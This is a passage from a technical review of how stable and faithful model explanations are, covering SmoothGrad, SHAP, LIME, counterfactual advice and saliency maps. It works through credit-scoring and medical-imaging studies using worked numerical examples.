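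Potyka and colleagues also argue that users should demand stable scores only where the model itself is stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a strict version of this claim. Where arbitrarily small input changes can make a model's output jump, no explanation that tracks the model locally can be stable. The proof has to exclude constant explanations, which are stable because they never change.

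*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, though it accepts that this depends on the criterion of faithfulness. The argument is plausible when the instability comes from sampling noise in the explainer, but much less so for the threshold, where the jump in the explanation accurately describes the model.

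### The noise level is a poor control

If stability and faithfulness conflict, a developer might hope to use σ to choose a balance. Tadesse and colleagues make the choice explicit instead, by searching for the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. For the two applicants, with explanations e₁ and e₂, a simple version minimises

e₁² + (e₂ − 1)² + λ(e₁ − e₂)²

where the first two terms measure the distance from the true slopes and λ is the weight on stability. With λ = 0, the answer is the true slopes, 0 and 1. With λ = 1 it is 0.33 and 0.67, and as λ grows both approach 0.5. SmoothGrad's values of 0.38 and 0.62 correspond to a λ of about 1.6, so a developer who picked σ = 0.1 would have put more weight on stability than on faithfulness, probably without knowing it.

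For some functions, increasing the noise level σ makes SmoothGrad less faithful without changing its stability. Tadesse and colleagues found this for a cubic function. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging turns it into 3x² + 3σ². Every explanation moves away from the true slope by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

Averaging can make both properties worse for an exponential function. It multiplies the slope of eˣ by e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 when σ = 1. Each slope is then 65% too high, and the difference between any two slopes grows by the same proportion. Yeh and colleagues also prove that averaging lowers sensitivity, but their theorem compares the sensitivity of the averaged explanation with the original's average sensitivity at nearby points. For an exponential, that average is 65% higher than the original's sensitivity at the point in question, so the two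 results are consistent.

Tadesse and colleagues note that faithfulness, stability and the other properties they study can all be perfect at once only if the model is linear. In a linear model, averaging has no effect because every noisy copy has the same slopes.

### Does averaging help when the lender retrains?

Averaging also cannot help with retraining when the model is linear. The March and April models are both linear, so SmoothGrad returns their weights unchanged, and the applicant's main reason still switches from card utilisation to debt ratio.

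Averaging the slope can help when retraining moves a threshold slightly. Suppose the next model's score starts to rise at 0.47 instead of 0.43. For the applicant at 0.46, the true slope drops from 1 to 0, but the averaged slope only from 0.62 to 0.46.

Ye and Farnia (2025) study this kind of stability in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They prove an upper limit on how much a SmoothGrad map can depend on any one training case. This limit falls as σ grows, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the training error and the size of the training steps. In one intermediate case, quadrupling σ halves the limit. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the averaged map and the original one. That limit grows in proportion to σ, so quadrupling σ quadruples it.

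These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors can behave differently. In the threshold example, tripling σ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the error at 0.40 only from 0.38 to 0.46, and no amount of noise raises it above 0.5. Ye and Farnia therefore also measured both quantities on photographs. As σ increased, the distance between two models' maps fell, while the distance from the original map rose.

In one experiment, they trained two networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map. Averaging raised the Jaccard similarity from 0.06 to 0.12 for plain gradients and from 0.09 to 0.16 for integrated gradients. These are large relative gains, but a similarity of 0.12 means that the two networks shared only about a fifth of their top pixels. Averaging also increased the overlap between networks with different architectures, though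 for both methods it stayed below the overlap between the two networks with the same architecture.

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unaveraged map, so in describing a trade-off between fidelity and stability they treat the raw gradient as the truth, as Tan and Tian do. They favour fidelity for debugging a model and stability for learning about the world, as do Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

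### Steadier explanations from steadier models

Tan and Tian prove a more encouraging result, that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations "for free", as in the paper's title. The averaged score in the threshold example is such a model. Its slope can change by at most about 4 per unit of debt ratio, so between 0.40 and 0.46 it can change by at most about 0.24, without any alteration to the explanation. The curvature bound for neural networks works the same way.

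However, "robust" has to cover explanations as well as predictions. As the ripple 0.01 × sin(100x) showed, a model's output can stay almost constant while its gradient changes sharply. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) also questions the link between the two kinds of robustness. It compares adversarially trained image classifiers and proposes a training method that changes how stable their explanations are while keeping their predictions robust. If developers can change the stability of explanations without affecting the robustness of predictions, they need to measure both.

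Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, compare the two approaches directly. They treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of some other model, which nobody has deployed, and define the explanation gap as

explanation gap = sum over inputs of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖²

where f is the real model and f̃ the substitute. In the threshold example, f̃ is the averaged score, and each applicant contributes 0.38², or about 0.15. The plain gradient has a gap of zero for any model, because it involves no substitute.

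For most explainers the substitute is not available, so the researchers use a proxy. They calculate how fine-grained each saliency map is, and take the difference between the explainer's map and the plain gradient map. On ten classes of photographs, with values multiplied by 10,000 and lower values meaning smoother maps, they found:

| Network and explanation | How fine-grained | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
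| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU, GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Softplus, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

GradCAM is an explainer that highlights broad regions of an image. The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than either smoothed explanation of the ReLU network, and had no gap. This supports smoothing the model when the lender or hospital can change it.

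The zero is true by definition, though, and the proxy can miss large errors. The measure ignores shifts in position, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but this means a map moved to the wrong part of the image would have the same score as the correct one. A small estimated gap shows that two maps have a similar texture, but it is little evidence that they highlight the same pixels.

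A more robust model may not have more plausible explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested image models whose training data contained a misleading shortcut. The models that coped best when the shortcut changed did not necessarily have more plausible explanations, nor did models with more plausible explanations necessarily rely less on the shortcut. A doctor who judges a model by whether its saliency maps look right could therefore choose the wrong one.

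### Checks for empty explanations

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple way to catch explanations that are stable because they do not depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Several methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps could not have been describing what the network had learned.

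Later accounts differ on whether SmoothGrad passed the check. Ye and Farnia report that it did, whereas Tadesse and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that SmoothGrad can lack faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues reran the check in 2019 by randomising the last layer of an image classifier and correlating the pixel rankings before and after. The correlation was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, so both rankings changed almost completely. But when they ignored the signs of the attributions, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62. An analyst could therefore pass or fail the same method, depending on whether the maps show the direction of an effect or only its size.

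An explanation can also pass the check and still be wrong. Changing the threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 lowers SmoothGrad's value at 0.46 from 0.62 to 0.08. SmoothGrad passes because its value clearly depends on the model, but the original value of 0.62 was wrong by 0.38.

An audit that combines stability and faithfulness into one number can hide low faithfulness. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the two separately, then combines them in a weighted average called a "Trust Score". With equal weights, an explanation that scores 1.0 for robustness and 0.3 for fidelity gets 0.65, which is higher than the score of an explanation with 0.6 on both.

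The same framework adds a tiny constant to each feature's score before converting the scores to shares, because some explainers sometimes give every feature a score of zero. An all-zero explanation then becomes equal shares for every feature. If the explanations for nearby inputs are also all zero, the robustness score is a perfect 1. A minimum standard for each property would avoid this problem, because high stability could not make up for low fidelity.

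### When stable methods disagree

Two explanation methods can each be stable and still give an applicant different main reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often rank different features as most important, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

Suppose the lender adds 0.4 × card utilisation to the threshold score. An applicant's debt ratio is 0.46, compared with a reference value of 0.30, and her utilisation is 0.20 above its reference value.

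| Feature | Gradient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Card utilisation | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The gradient ranks debt ratio first, and SHAP ranks card utilisation first. Both calculations are deterministic and free of errors. The gradient measures how the score would change if each feature moved slightly from its present value, while SHAP divides the difference between this applicant's score and the reference score among the features.

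Yeh and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, come from the explanation with the lowest infidelity when the changes remove random groups of features, with a particular weighting. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on the change being considered. For a letter explaining a refusal, the comparison with a reference applicant is probably closer to what the reader wants to know, whereas advice about small improvements requires the gradient.

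Explanations can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Potyka and colleagues tested explainers on logistic regression, where the correct effects are known, and found that both LIME and SHAP could give unfaithful results, although LIME did well overall. They also apply to credit Rudin's point that an explanation can match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. If a model penalizes a mostly low-income ethnic group, an approximation based on income alone could hide that penalty. Averaging over more samples would make the approximation more stable but would not reveal the role of ethnicity. People can also create misleading explanations deliberately, so an outside auditor needs access to the model as well as its explanations.

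### Guarantees about a set of features

A different kind of stability bears more directly on whether the stated reasons are enough to account for a decision. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, consider explanations that only list the features that matter. They call such a list stable if the model makes the same prediction from the listed features alone as from the full input, and still makes it whichever other features are added back.

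The paper's opening example fails this test. An image classifier correctly predicts "goldfish" when given only the quarter of a photograph that SHAP ranks highest. Restoring one more small patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

The refused applicant from March passes the test. With every other feature set to its average, her card utilisation and debt ratio contribute 2.0 points, which is above the cut-off of 1.5, and adding her late payments only raises the total to 2.3. In April the same two features again contribute 2.0 points. No other pair is enough for a refusal in either month. Her top reason changed when the lender retrained the model, but the sufficient pair did not, so a letter giving both features as joint reasons would have been the same in both months.

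With ten features and two of them listed, a lender can check all 2⁸, or 256, ways of adding the others. A photograph divided into 64 patches, with 16 listed, has 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. For such cases, Xue and colleagues smooth the model. The new classifier hides features at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the original classifier's outputs over many such partial inputs. Its outputs then change only gradually as features come and go, which gives a guarantee without checking the combinations:

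number of features that anyone can safely add = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ), rounded down

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes when the classifier sees only the listed features. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the guarantee covers one additional feature with λ = 1/4 and three with λ = 1/8. Stronger guarantees require the classifier to decide from less information, which can make it less accurate. They also apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the organisation has to deploy that one.

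*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) weakens the guarantee so that it applies to any classifier. The method adds random sets of features to the list and counts how often the prediction stays the same. About 150 trials are enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, however many combinations there are. With an estimate of 95%, some additions could still reverse the decision, and a lender could not rule out that one of them matches what a loan officer later learns about the applicant.

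## What has been measured in credit?

Researchers have measured how stable explanations are on loan and credit card data by rerunning the explainer, retraining the model, resampling the borrowers and adding small errors to applications. Most did not test faithfulness, so their results show how often the reasons change but not whether those reasons accurately describe how the model decided.

### Rerunning LIME on one application

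LIME samples at random, so it can give different reasons for the same refusal by the same model. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two checks of how much its explanations vary between runs and applied them to credit data. The Variables Stability Index compares every pair of runs and averages the share of selected features they have in common. If a lender asks for three features and the runs share two on average, the index is 67%. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether a feature's coefficient could be the same in different runs.

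*Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) reports that repeated LIME runs on a default model gave similar results, apart from small changes in the size of the coefficients. But with 100 input features, LIME's explanations were uninformative. Visani and colleagues found the same with a gradient-boosted model, where LIME gave almost every feature a similar, low score. They explain that with so many features, all points are almost equally far from the applicant, so LIME can't focus on similar cases.

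Neither index measures faithfulness. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) measured both faithfulness and stability. Its measure of faithfulness was the R² of LIME's linear formula, which is the share of the model's variation near the case that the formula reproduces. Widening the neighbourhood LIME considers made the coefficients more stable but lowered R², so the method finds the widest neighbourhood that still reaches a chosen R², such as 0.9.

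They also warn that LIME's default L2 penalty can shrink the coefficients towards zero when the neighbourhood is narrow. With one feature, the coefficient is the true slope times S/(S + 1), where S is the weighted spread of the sampled points. If S is 0.25, a true slope of 1 comes out as 0.2 in every run with that spread. They tested the method on an artificial curve and on medical data, but not on loans.

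### Retraining a card-default model

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models (XGBoost) on the Taiwanese card data, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. For each model, they added up each feature's absolute SHAP values over all accounts and ranked the 79 features by the total.

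| Feature | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two-month payment delay in September | 2nd in 93, 1st in 4, 3rd in 3 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| September payment | 3rd to 7th |
| August payment | 4th to 9th |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight-month payment delay in April | 79th in all 100 |

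The top two and the lowest-ranked features had stable ranks, and those in the middle moved most. The stability at the bottom means little because only two of the 30,000 accounts had an eight-month delay in April, so that feature was almost bound to rank low. The revolving-credit feature may move because the model can use the same status in neighbouring months as a close substitute, but Lin and Wang did not test this.

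These ranks cover the whole portfolio, and a feature that matters little overall can be the main reason for one refusal. In the data, 322 accounts had a three-month payment delay in September. Suppose the delay feature contributes 1.0 to the score of each of those customers and 0.01 to everyone else's. Its average contribution is about 0.02, far below that of a feature that contributes 0.1 to every customer's score. But for a customer with the delay, it contributes ten times as much as the other feature. Reason codes can therefore come from the middle of the overall ranking, where the ranks were least steady.

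Black and colleagues trained neural networks on the same data with different seeds, and the networks shared 76% of an applicant's top five features. That result is closer to what a refused applicant would experience. Lin and Wang did not measure stability for individual customers or test faithfulness, but they advise lenders to look more closely at any top-ranked feature with an unstable rank before using it in a letter to a customer.

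### Rare defaults and expensive loans

Most borrowers repay, so credit data contain few defaults. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) found that SHAP and LIME explanations of XGBoost and random forests became less stable as defaults became rarer. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended this test to logistic regression and neural networks, and to versions of all four models that account for how much money each mistake would cost.

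Ordinary training treats a default on a small loan and a default on a large one as equally bad mistakes. In Ballegeer and colleagues' cost-sensitive version, a borrower's expected cost is

(1 − s) × 0.75 × loan amount, if the borrower defaults

s × cost of turning away a good customer, if the borrower repays

where s is the predicted probability of default and 0.75 is the share of the loan that the lender loses. Three of the four cost-sensitive models minimise the average of this cost directly. The random forest instead uses costs to choose its splits.

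The researchers used four datasets, including Give Me Some Credit and a version of German Credit. For each, they created training sets with default rates from 1% to 30% and retrained every model on 25 different samples at each rate. After each retraining, they explained the same 300 test cases. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a feature's importance divided by its mean, averaged over all features. They also used sequential rank agreement, which averages the variance of the ranks of all features that reach the top ten in any run. Higher values on either measure mean less stability.

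The cost-sensitive models gave less stable SHAP and LIME explanations at every default rate on all four datasets, as measured by the coefficient of variation. Explanations also became less stable as defaults became rarer, especially at default rates below 5%, and more so for the cost-sensitive models. Results on the rank measure were mostly similar, but on two datasets SHAP's instability did not rise steadily as defaults became rarer, and on German Credit the cost-sensitive models' LIME explanations were not consistently less stable.

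A few large loans may explain part of the difference. Suppose 99 defaulters borrowed $2,000 each and one borrowed $50,000. The large loan carries 20% of the total weight, so a sample that omits it can produce a quite different model. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 21 for these 100 borrowers. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the model mixes what predicts default with what makes a default expensive.

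The effect of imbalance is harder to interpret because the researchers kept each training set the same size, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaults. By their sampling rule, a German Credit training set had about 210 defaults at the 30% rate and only 7 at the 1% rate. Every sample at 30% contains all 210, while almost every sample at 1% contains a different 7 of them. A bank with 5,000 defaults among 500,000 loans also has a default rate of 1%, but its explanations could be much more stable. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of defaults fixed and adding borrowers who repaid.

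Neither measure is limited to the main reasons. The coefficient of variation gives a minor feature as much influence as the top one. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the top ten includes all of them. Ballegeer and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

The financial case for cost-sensitive training was also mixed. With XGBoost, it cut average expected cost by 55% relative to giving every borrower the average default rate, up from 29% without it. But savings from the yes-or-no decisions rose only from 47.5% to 49.1%, and the models did not differ significantly on that measure. AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.803.

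A lender could instead train an ordinary model and adjust the cut-off for each loan's size afterwards. Ballegeer and colleagues point out that this leaves SHAP and LIME explanations unchanged, because both methods explain the raw score. However, the explanations would then omit the effect of the loan's size on the cut-off, even for an applicant who was refused $50,000 but whose score would have been good enough for $5,000.

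In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck apply the same two measures to overall importance rankings and to explanations of individual cases, and add a third for individual cases. They conclude in their conference abstract that predictive performance alone does not show that a model is reliable. The abstract contains no figures and no mention of a test of faithfulness.

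### Small errors in an application

An applicant's recorded income may be slightly wrong because of rounding or an old payslip. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested whether such errors change the explanation. They made 20 copies of each of 100 test cases and added 3% random noise to the numerical features. They used German Credit and two non-credit datasets, on customers leaving a telecoms company and employees leaving their jobs.

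Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability is

index = 1 − (average weighted change in attributions / weighted size of the original attributions)

with a minimum of 0. The weights are proportional to 1/rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second. These are the average scores on German Credit, where 1 means no change:

| Model | SHAP | SHAP, after balancing | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
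| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.713 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.654 |

The random forest, which averages many separately built trees, had the most stable explanations. But it was the worst at identifying bad credit risks on the original data, with an F1 score of 0.49 compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for the other three models, which build trees in sequence. F1 combines the share of predicted defaulters who default with the share of defaulters that the model finds.

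Văduva and colleagues balanced the data with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome. The scores changed only slightly on German Credit, but LightGBM's score fell from 0.936 to 0.700 on the employee data, where the outcome is rarer. This does not contradict Ballegeer and colleagues' finding that explanations are steadier when defaults are more common, because that study balanced its data with real borrowers and measured retraining stability rather than input stability.

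The index can be high even when the main reason changes. Suppose an applicant's attributions are 1.05 for card utilisation, 1.00 for debt ratio and 0.30 for late payments, and noise always changes them to 1.00, 1.05 and 0.30. The top reason changes from card utilisation to debt ratio, but the index is 0.95, higher than the averages for XGBoost and LightGBM. The index can also fall to 0 while the order of the reasons stays the same, as it would if every attribution doubled.

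The noise may also have been smaller than the stated 3%. Thirteen of German Credit's 20 features are categorical, and the researchers left them unchanged. Their published algorithm also appears to add the noise after rescaling the features. If the rescaling sets the average to zero, a nearly average income gets almost no noise. For example, if incomes had an average of $3,900 and a standard deviation of $1,500, the typical error for an income of $4,000 would be $3 instead of $120.

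Văduva and colleagues also checked whether the index mainly reflects how smooth the model is. Across cases, its correlation with prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests, but only 0.33 to 0.44 for the other models. Part of the random forest's advantage therefore comes from its steadier scores. They did not retrain the models or test faithfulness.

### What a Kendall's W of 0.99 can show

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) concludes that SHAP rankings for XGBoost are suitable for the documentation that US bank regulators expect, because the rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.99. The rankings for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, had a W of only 0.50.

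Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With m rankings of n features,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is found by adding up each feature's ranks across all the rankings, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. W also gives the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For the 30 rankings in this study, the average correlation was 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.48 for the LSTM.

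Uddin and Aziz trained the models on a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. They then drew 30 random samples of 200 test transactions and ranked the features by SHAP importance in each. They don't mention retraining the models for this test. A high W therefore shows that another analyst using the same model and explainer on another 200 transactions would get a similar overall ranking. That is useful in a model's documentation, but it is not evidence that the ranking would stay similar after retraining or that the reasons for flagging one transaction are stable.

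Like other rank correlations, W says little about the top features when there are many others. Suppose the top two features swap places in half of the rankings. Then

W = 1 − 6 / (n³ − n)

W is 0.9999999 for the 431 features in the fraud data. It would still be about 0.99 if the top 90 features were in a random order in every sample. The actual disagreement was probably more spread out, but the figure is not enough to rule this out. Lin and Wang's rankings had a W of 0.9775, even though one feature ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. With their 79 features and 100 models, W would have been 0.998 if the top ten had been in random order. The very small p-values often reported with W show only that the rankings agree more than random ones would.

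The comparison between XGBoost and the LSTM also mixes the effect of the model with that of the explainer. Uddin and Aziz used an exact SHAP method for XGBoost and an approximate one for the LSTM. When they applied a different SHAP method to the LSTM, the two methods' rankings correlated at only 0.49. Some of the LSTM's low score may therefore come from its explainer. Using one explainer on both models, with the same 30 samples, would help separate the two effects.

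A third model, which uses a network of linked transactions, scored a perfect 1.000, but SHAP ranked 64 compressed features that the model calculates internally instead of the original features. Uddin and Aziz acknowledge that the score measures only the stability of these compressed features. An investigator could not use "dimension 17 was high" as a reason for blocking a payment. Retraining could also give dimension 17 a different meaning, because training does not fix the order of the compressed features.

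Unlike the other studies of retraining and input noise, this study tested faithfulness. The researchers kept only the top five features and measured how well the model could still detect fraud. The LSTM scored 0.4949, which they describe as near chance. XGBoost scored 0.5000, which is no better in practice, yet they recommend its explanations. Removing the top five features lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.19, so the model does rely on them. Blanking out more than 400 features may break the model whichever five remain. The LSTM's score with ten features was −0.0014, but an AUC cannot be negative, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them.

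### Advice that fails after retraining

Retraining also affects counterfactual explanations, because an applicant may spend months acting on one. Suppose the refused applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 of it towards debt, which gives her debt ratio of 45%. These are her scores if she follows three different pieces of advice, with approval at 1.5 or below:

| Advice | March model | April model |
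|---|---|---|
| Cut card utilisation to 53% | 1.49 | 1.76 |
| Raise monthly income to $5,700 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Cut utilisation to 64% and debt ratio to 37% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Advice that changes one feature works only under the model that produced it. The combined advice works under both because it keeps her utilisation and debt ratio close to the pattern among past borrowers, where the two models agree.

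Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that survives a range of changes to the model. Their method searches for a new position x′ that minimises

the largest loss(x′) over all changes to the weights up to size ρ + λ × cost of moving to x′

where the loss is high if the model would still refuse her. The weights for utilisation and debt ratio changed by a combined distance of √5, or about 2.24, between March and April. To be safe against every change of that size, she could cut her utilisation to 56% and her debt ratio to 33%. That is 50% more effort than the combined advice in the table.

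Much of the extra effort guards against models that would fit past borrowers badly. For a related reason, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, limit the change in a model's predictions instead of its weights. The weights can change a great deal while predictions on realistic cases hardly change.

Smoother models can help when the original model is irregular. A neural network might approve applicants in a small pocket close to the refused applicant, and a search for the smallest change would find that pocket. A network trained with another seed may not have it. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that counterfactuals for neural networks often failed after a change of seed or the removal of one training case. Asking people to make larger changes did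 not reliably solve the problem. Counterfactuals lasted better where the model's output changed slowly around them, and the paper introduces a search for such places. But smoothness cannot solve the problem in the table, because the March and April models are already linear.

Ensembles should make advice last longer if the lender deploys an ensemble each time it retrains. In the earlier example, averaging 15 models reduced the variance from 1.0 to 0.35, and so the standard deviation by about 40%. A safety margin based on the standard deviation could shrink by the same proportion. A further difficulty with voting is that the members may each suggest different changes. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2024) shows that simple ways of extending ensembles to give counterfactuals lack several desirable properties.

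A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as six months, whatever the new model predicts. The lender, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk of retraining.

### Which design choices have direct evidence?

| Design choice | Test on credit data | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging models with different seeds | Retraining, German and Taiwanese data | More stable attributions |
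| Cost-sensitive loss | Retraining on new samples, four datasets | Less stable |
| More real defaults in the training data | Retraining on new samples, four datasets | Mostly more stable |
| Artificial defaults (SMOTE) | Input noise, German Credit | Small, mixed changes |
| Random forest instead of sequential trees | Input noise, German Credit | More stable, especially compared with XGBoost |

The evidence for weight decay, smooth activations and curvature penalties comes from outside lending. None of the credit studies in this section compared models with and without monotonic constraints, or measured whether explainable boosting machines give the same reasons after a lender retrains them. None tracked the reasons one lender gave the same applicants across successive monthly model updates.

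## What has been measured in medicine?

As with credit data, nobody could say which list of top features was correct for the models trained on tables of patient data. The list changed with the random seed in the warfarin networks and with the penalty strength in the gene-panel models. With medical images, researchers can also check a saliency map against a radiologist's marks of where the disease is.

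### Comparing a map with a radiologist's marks

A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is Jaccard similarity applied to pixels. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels, the map highlights 200, and 60 are in both, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25.

Deciding which pixels count as highlighted requires a cut-off. To avoid choosing one, researchers can try every cut-off and plot precision (the share of highlighted pixels that the radiologist marked, here 30%) against recall (the share of marked pixels that the map highlights, here 60%). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a map that ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one. For a random map, it is roughly the share of the image that the radiologist marked, so 0.01 for a lesion that fills 1% of the image.

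Agreement with a radiologist does not make a map faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. Those regions need not contain any disease. If a model recognises a collapsed lung mainly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, for example, a faithful map would have to highlight the drain.

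| The model relies on | The map highlights | Agrees with the radiologist | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collapsed area | The collapsed area | Yes | Yes |
| The drain | The drain | No | Yes |
| The drain | The collapsed area | Yes | No |

The last case is the most dangerous, because a doctor would conclude that the model had found the collapse and would have no warning that it might miss patients who have not yet had a drain.

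*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined explanation maps for one network's correct COVID-19 predictions. The maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, often in the lower lungs. But the finer-grained gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the image, which the network may have been using as shortcuts.

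Changing the image is a more direct way to find shortcuts. *RoentMod* adds artificial signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray and measures how a model's predictions for several diseases change. If adding fluid around the lungs raises the predicted probability of an enlarged heart, but radiologists see no enlargement in the altered image, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

### The most repeatable maps

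*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images with outlines of collapsed lungs, and the other had 14,863 images with boxes around pneumonia. The researchers compared the saliency maps with these marks. They also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same type, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common.

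| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the marks (AUPRC)** | | |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| **Similarity after retraining** | | |
| XRAI, the most repeatable method | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| SmoothGrad, the least repeatable method | 0.176 | 0.270 |
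| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |

The average map combines the marks from all the training and validation images. It is perfectly stable and contains no information about the individual patient, yet for pneumonia it agreed with the marks better than seven of the eight methods did. A disease tends to appear in similar places across patients, so a map can score fairly well just by highlighting the usual area.

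XRAI had the best agreement with the marks and the highest retraining stability on both datasets, but it failed a version of the weight-randomisation check. Randomising the network's weights changed XRAI's maps less than they normally differ between patients, which was the minimum change needed to pass. This may be because XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them, and those regions depend on the image alone. The maps still partly reflected what the network had learned, since they agreed with the marks significantly better when the network had been trained than when its weights were random.

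Arun and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps were less repeatable than even the plain gradient's. Ye and Farnia found that the same kind of averaging made maps from different networks more alike, but they counted shared top pixels in photographs. The different measures may explain the different results. Arun and colleagues also compared only two trained networks of the same type.

They recommend a network trained to locate disease if a doctor needs to know where the disease is. Such a network can show the probable location, but it does not explain a separate classifier's diagnosis.

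*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. All seven were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the relevant findings, and the gap varied with the disease.

Later work has not shown that any one method is clearly best. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) found that no method met all four of their criteria on images of bones and joints. XRAI passed their sensitivity test, so a result from one set of images may not apply to another.

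The overlap between the maps and the experts' marks also varies between training runs. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained each of three chest X-ray models five times, changing only the initial weights, and the overlap varied substantially. A hospital should therefore be wary of an overlap score from a single run.

### Testing maps without marks

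Removal tests, like the one Bhusal and colleagues used on photographs, do not require marked images. *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* uses one and also measures how much explanations overlap with marked lesions in the eye. The overlap shows whether an explanation matches the disease, while the change in prediction after removal shows whether it matches what the model relies on.

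*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the parts of chest X-rays that each saliency map ranked highest and measured how well the model predicted from them. A random selection of pixels scored 0.683. Integrated gradients scored 0.711, but adding SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.639. XRAI scored 0.610 and GradCAM 0.594, although their maps looked more focused.

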